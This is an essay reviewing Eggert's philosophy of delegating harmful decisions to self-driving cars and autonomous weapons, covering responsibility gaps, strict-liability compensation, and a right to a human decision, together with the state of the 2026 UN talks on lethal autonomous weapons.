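As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In November, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward (reproduced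 in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

The New Indian Express reported that the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters the process should establish which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. If Eggert is right, that standard is too permissive, because a weapon could meet it and still kill people who have a right not to be harmed. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should take the conduct of war beyond control (Spoljaric 2026, *ICRC president*). On Eggert's account, delegates who adopt that aim will have to decide whether people must be able to stop a weapon after they activate it, and how much speed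 to give up for that.

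## Delegating harmful decisions to AI, 2023 to 2026

Most arguments about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons concern whether they would save lives or lead to more deaths. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) considers the two technologies together and asks what else matters when people let a machine decide whom to harm. She presented versions of the paper at Harvard and in Amsterdam in 2019. It covers only narrow AI, which is designed for a specific task such as identifying targets. She calls it a rough sketch and leaves most of its problems open.

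### How a machine can wrong someone

A pedestrian has a right that drivers not run her over, and each driver has a matching duty. On the usual view, a driver violates her right by breaching that duty. A self-driving car has no duties, because it cannot understand or respond to moral demands. So if the car kills her, it is unclear how anyone has violated her right.

Eggert's puzzle is about harms that nobody can trace to a human breach of duty. For example, the engineers may have tested the car thoroughly before it did something they could not have predicted. The obvious answer, that the people who designed the car or sent it out have wronged her, does not settle such cases.

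Eggert thinks that treating the collision as simply bad luck, like a lightning strike, takes the pedestrian's right too lightly. Being hit by a self-driving car differs from both being hit by a reckless driver and being hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling. A defender of the bad-luck view could reply that society may compensate the pedestrian's family without deciding that anyone wronged her, as it does after a flood. Eggert answers that victims whose rights have been infringed have a stronger claim to compensation than victims of bad luck.

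The philosopher Judith Thomson held that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Her view would explain why the pedestrian has a claim to compensation. But Jeff McMahan raised a well-known objection, that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right because it cannot be under a moral constraint. Eggert suspects that to use Thomson's view here, philosophers would have to invent a new category of agent that can breach duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them.

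Engineers might instead build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert compares this to John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. In Mahi Hardalupas's version, the person inside uses a moral rulebook to produce moral decisions. Eggert objects that doing one's duty involves knowing that one is under a constraint and choosing to respect it. A simpler problem is that a machine that only behaves as if it had duties still has none to breach, so the same puzzle arises when it kills someone.

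Eggert's own vocabulary suggests another answer. She accepts that people can infringe a right while acting permissibly, as when a bystander turns a trolley onto one person to save five. A company that releases a fleet of cars knows that they will eventually kill somebody. Even if releasing them is justified, the company may infringe the rights of those they kill and owe their families something. The wrong would then lie in a human decision, even if nobody was at fault. Eggert would probably reply that this treats the machine too much like an ordinary tool, since she assumes the car makes its own decision, but the company still chose to let it do so.

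### Moral receptiveness

Eggert's criticism of the rulebook leads her to argue that a good moral agent has a three-part quality she calls "moral receptiveness". The agent can perceive that something moral is at stake. The agent can also reason about it, which includes weighing values against each other and handling new situations. Finally, the agent wants to get the decision right and worries about getting it wrong.

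Eggert says that some things should be difficult. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children will live. Something would be wrong with a mother who found this easy, even if she chose as well as anyone could.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser had already argued that robots cannot make moral decisions for the right reasons. Eggert also argues that people owe it to each other to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing, because a just society depends on its members being able to prefer justice to injustice. For the same reason, nobody would appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge. Many people are callous or careless, but she thinks this only means that we should not trust every human with such decisions either.

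Eggert does not think that every decision needs a receptive agent. Receptivity may be decisive in criminal sentencing, but it doesn't matter for sorting recycling. It probably matters most in decisions that call for a judgement about justice, or in which someone must sacrifice an innocent person to prevent a greater harm.

Her doubts about machine reasoning look weaker now than when she wrote the paper. She used a version of the trolley case in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Many people think this is wrong but would turn the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person. Eggert doubted that programmers could code this distinction or that a machine could learn it from examples.

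According to Stanford University's *Benchmarking agents*, researchers tried the second method by training a model called Delphi from the bottom up to reproduce common-sense moral judgements, using a specially compiled "moral textbook". Current large language models can also explain why many people distinguish the footbridge and side-track trolley cases, and can apply the explanation to new cases. If the second part of receptiveness is the ability to produce good moral reasoning, these models have a good deal of it.

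According to an article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, Anthropic's language model Claude may be able to model moral judgement, but that may not be the same as exercising it. Aristotle similarly argued that someone can produce a correct sentence by chance, or under another person's guidance, without knowing any grammar.

A fluent answer about trolleys is poor evidence of a wish to do right, because a psychopath could give one too. But people cannot observe a judge's motives directly either, and they trust her because of how she behaves over many years, especially when it would be easier to behave badly. A machine could in principle build up the same kind of record. Someone who says that it would still not care needs a reason that does not depend on its behaviour, such as its lack of consciousness.

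Eggert sets aside whether AI could become morally receptive, perhaps more so than people. Her argument is strongest for the narrow systems she had in mind, because software that only classifies radar signals, for example, cannot recognize that anything moral is at stake.

### Different rules for people, cars and weapons

Eggert argues that the rules that bind a person doing a job would be too permissive for a machine doing the same job.

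Suppose a car with one passenger can avoid five pedestrians only by driving off a cliff. If the passenger were driving, she would usually have no duty to sacrifice herself for five strangers. A government, however, must treat all its citizens' lives as equally valuable, so perhaps it should require self-driving cars to minimise deaths. The car would then have to drive off the cliff, even though its passenger could have refused to do so as the driver. Eggert leaves open whether manufacturers, governments or individual owners should set the rule.

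In a footnote she suggests that impartial crash software might be justified on the grounds that people who benefit from safer roads would reasonably agree to bear some risk from it. This resembles the reasoning she rejected in her work on humanitarian intervention, where other philosophers said that victims of a massacre had reason to accept being bombed. Her positions are consistent because she had objected to counting escape from a wrong as a benefit, whereas self-driving cars protect people mostly from accidents.

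For weapons, she argues, as in her 2022 paper, that fear and ignorance can excuse a soldier but not a robot. She concludes that the moral rules for autonomous weapons must be much stricter than those for soldiers. But a soldier who kills an innocent person under duress may escape blame and still do wrong, in which case morality already forbids him to shoot, and the same rule would forbid a weapon to shoot. The argument works better for legal rules, which permit soldiers to do some things for which they have, at best, a moral excuse.

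Eggert also thinks the rules must differ between cars, which should minimise harm overall, and weapons, which should attack only people who are liable to be harmed. She calls the pattern "Double Divergence" because the rules for machines differ from those for humans and also vary with the setting, whereas the same moral principles apply to a person at home, on the road and at war.

It is not clear that the second difference has much to do with machines. An ambulance driver and a sniper also have different aims, and on Eggert's view one morality covers both. She concedes that one could describe her pattern as the same principles giving different results for different kinds of agent, and says the choice between the two descriptions is merely semantic. But it seems to be more than that, because it affects how philosophers can work out what machines may do. They can rely on what they already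 know about harm if the principles are the same, but may need new concepts if the principles are new, such as "autonomising", which Eggert suggests could be a third category alongside doing harm and allowing it.

### Who answers for the harm

Andreas Matthias coined the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to military robots in 2007. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens summarise Sparrow's argument that such robots would be independent enough for people to deny responsibility for what they do, yet too unlike us for anyone to blame them meaningfully.

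Other philosophers think the harm can be traced to someone, and Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend a view of this kind. Eggert gives a version based on a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a commander who knew that a weapon might cause wrongful harm might have been reckless to use it, and one who did not know might have been negligent. But a commander may know of a tiny risk, reduce it as far as she can and reasonably decide that the mission is worth it. If the weapon then causes wrongful harm, she has been neither reckless nor negligent.

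More recent work also traces responsibility to earlier human choices. Wood (2025) argues that commanders can keep clear lines of responsibility for weapons that operate without live supervision if they set limits on targets and operations in advance. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) attributes any responsibility gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to anything inherent in the technology. Limits set in advance would probably make gaps rarer, but they can't rule out an unforeseeable error within them.

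Michael Robillard thinks autonomous systems are enough like corporate agents that we can treat them as we treat institutions. Eggert objects that this approach, like tracing harm to individuals, may underestimate how far a system's actions are its own. She adds that autonomy comes in degrees and that one system may do some things independently and others under human control, so a theory of responsibility has to allow for such variation.

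Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, with what they call a "blank check". Eggert discusses a similar proposal by Maximilian Kiener and asks whether accepting responsibility could be a duty and whether anyone could enforce it. A minister who signed such a promise could pay the victims and resign, but it is less clear how her signature could make her deserve punishment for a killing she did not order or foresee.

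As in her chapter on human control, Eggert separates compensation from punishment. Only punishment requires a guilty person. Someone may owe compensation because they caused the harm, belong to a community that owes it, or benefited from an injustice. She says responsibility gaps may exist but need not trouble us when it comes to compensation.

### "Killer pays"

In "'Killer Pays'", Diego Mauri works out how compensation without fault might operate in war. The chapter appears in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* alongside Eggert's chapter on human control. Mauri distinguishes three cases. Existing law makes a state responsible if it deliberately sends a weapon against people it may not attack, or if it fails to test or supervise a weapon properly. But if the state takes every reasonable precaution and its weapon still picks the wrong target, which Mauri calls a "false positive",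 the state has broken no rule and owes nothing.

He points out that this gap already exists for human mistakes. A claims commission held that Ethiopia was not responsible for damage from air raids on six civilian sites in Eritrea, and said that bombing always involves some regrettable errors. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon called it an "honest mistake". States often give victims' families money in such cases without admitting that they owe it.

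Mauri would make states strictly liable for false positives, so they would have to pay without proof of fault. He models this on a 1972 treaty that makes states pay for damage on the ground caused by space objects they launch. Launching a satellite is lawful but dangerous, and people on the ground have no part in it. Under his proposed treaty, victims might apply directly to a claims commission. States could not simply pay and stop testing their weapons, because the ordinary rules would still apply to careless states.

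The precedent is not very encouraging. After a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid half of what Canada claimed, without expressly admitting liability under the treaty. Mauri also concedes that the first states to use autonomous weapons may refuse to join his scheme.

Eggert mentions strict liability in a footnote and sets it aside, although it fits her claim about compensation well. She and Mauri disagree about what moral problem, if any, remains once victims have been compensated. Mauri concludes that responsibility gaps are no reason to ban autonomous weapons. Eggert thinks a world is in "better moral order" when the duty to repair a wrong falls on someone who was responsible for it. On her view, then, a state that pays compensation for a false positive has met an important demand of justice, but there may still be a reason to prefer that a human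 make the decision, so that someone can answer for it.

### Fewer deaths or someone to answer for them

Eggert considers it harder to determine how much that reason weighs than whether gaps exist. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers in a city wrongfully kill 100 people a year and that someone can be held responsible for each death. Self-driving cars would kill 60, but nobody could be held responsible for any of those deaths.

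If both kinds of driver killed 60 people, Eggert would prefer the world in which someone can answer for the deaths. She thinks repairing wrongs has value in itself, though she denies that the prospect of repair makes causing the harm any more permissible. But if one kind killed 100 people and the other 60, she says it would be "fetishistic" to prefer the 100 deaths just to have wrongdoers who can make amends. That would treat the extra 40 victims as a means to rectification. Rectification matters because people's rights matter, so it makes little sense to let more people die for its sake.

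This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with her other statement that the possibility of rectification might in principle outweigh other considerations. If the self-driving cars killed 99 people instead of 60, the one person they saved could make the same complaint as the 40. Perhaps accountability can outweigh only smaller harms, such as broken wrists. It could also matter indirectly, because manufacturers who never had to answer for a death might take less care, and the 60 deaths might become 120. That is a strong practical reason for accountability, but Eggert has its intrinsic value in mind.

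Strict liability would make the choice easier. If the manufacturers had to compensate the families of all 60 victims, the city would save 40 lives and lose only the chance to blame or punish someone and hear a sincere apology.

Eggert also points out that the 60 who die need not be among the 100 who would have died with human drivers. If only 40 of them are, the new cars save 60 people and kill 20 who would have survived. She thinks this kind of control over who is at risk may be welcome in war if it moves risk away from innocent people, but on the roads nearly everyone is innocent. If the cars reduced everybody's risk, even the 20 had reason to accept them beforehand. But if they protected passengers and made walking more dangerous, pedestrians would have a serious objection, even though total deaths fell to 60.

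### The robot on the footbridge

Delegation might even seem to make a forbidden act permissible. On one account, pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong partly because the person who pushes him uses him as a means. A robot that pushed him would have no intentions of the relevant kind, so its act would not be wrong in this way and might be permissible.

Eggert calls this the problem of "Perverting Permissibility". If the robot may push the man, it is hard to explain why nobody may put it on the bridge. It is just as hard to explain why a person who may not push him herself may arrange for a robot to do it.

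In war, a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, foreseeing that nearby civilians will die, seems to act differently from one who kills civilians to spread terror. When an autonomous weapon destroys the factory and kills the civilians, people may be unable to find out whether the deaths were an aim of the attack or a side effect, and so lack information they need to judge whether the deaths were justified.

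Eggert suggests resolving the problem by focusing more on victims' rights and less on the agent. The man on the bridge has a right not to be killed, whoever or whatever pushes him. Programmers could protect such rights by giving a weapon a rule such as "never kill civilians". Taken literally, this rule would also forbid the attack on the factory, which many people think a human pilot may carry out. Eggert may welcome this, since she wants stricter rules for weapons. But the rule would not help a car that cannot avoid hitting someone, and it does not explain why a robot pushing the man would be worse than a robot turning the trolley.

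A more ordinary answer is that someone who puts a robot on the bridge to push the man is using him as a means herself, just as a person who sets a trap is responsible for what the trap does. This settles the case in which she knows what the robot will do, but not the case in which she tells it to save as many lives as possible and it decides on its own to push him.

### The right to a human decision

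In her AI2050 project, Eggert extends these questions beyond physical harm. According to Schmidt Sciences, she examines whether people have a right against algorithmic decisions in certain contexts.

In her interview with Schmidt Sciences, Eggert distinguished two ways to defend a right to a human decision. One is based on its effects, since a defendant may be better able to argue his case before a human judge, and someone can hold the judge to account. The other is that, because of the kind of beings people are, another person should make certain decisions about them.

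One objection to the first defence, which Cox (2026) calls the Better Decision Argument, is that if the point of having a human judge is to get a fair and accountable decision, people have a right only to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further and argues that the law should sometimes require people to use AI when it outperforms them. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when an AI system's values are close enough to ours to make delegation rational. A rights-based view adds the question of whether the person affected has a claim against delegating the decision at all.

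The second defence escapes the objection because it treats a human decision-maker as part of what people are owed, but its defenders must then explain why. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), offers an explanation close to Eggert's idea of receptiveness. On her account, when a court sentences someone to life in prison or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, the person affected deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for them. Susienka thinks an AI decision could degrade that person's dignity even if human experts would have decided the same way. She adds that those who hand over such decisions also degrade themselves, because they stop using their own moral capacities.

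This argument is persuasive when a judge thinks hard about a sentence, but less so when an official spends two minutes on each file. A prisoner might reasonably prefer a more accurate machine decision to a careless human one. That may be a reason to favor a right to a human decision over a ban on machine decisions, since the prisoner could waive the right.

Eggert said in an interview that some things may be worth doing ourselves even if AI could do them better, such as governing ourselves and writing wedding vows. She also objected to describing AI's role in our lives as inevitable, and said that citizens of a democracy should decide what AI is for.

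She continued to discuss these subjects in public in 2026. In May she joined Taiwan's former cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, a Google DeepMind engineer and an artist for the LAS Art Foundation's *Panel Discussion* (2026). On 1 June she and Stuart Russell opened and closed the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Conference on Ethics and Agentic AI* (2026), which considered in what sense AI agents are agents. Her Stanford University profile lists no papers on AI after 2024, so she has yet to publish a full theory of the right to a human decision.

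Such a theory would have to reconcile that right with her appeal to democracy. Voters might choose to let AI sentence criminals because it is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. If a defendant has a right to a human judge, the majority is not entitled to take it away, even in a free vote.
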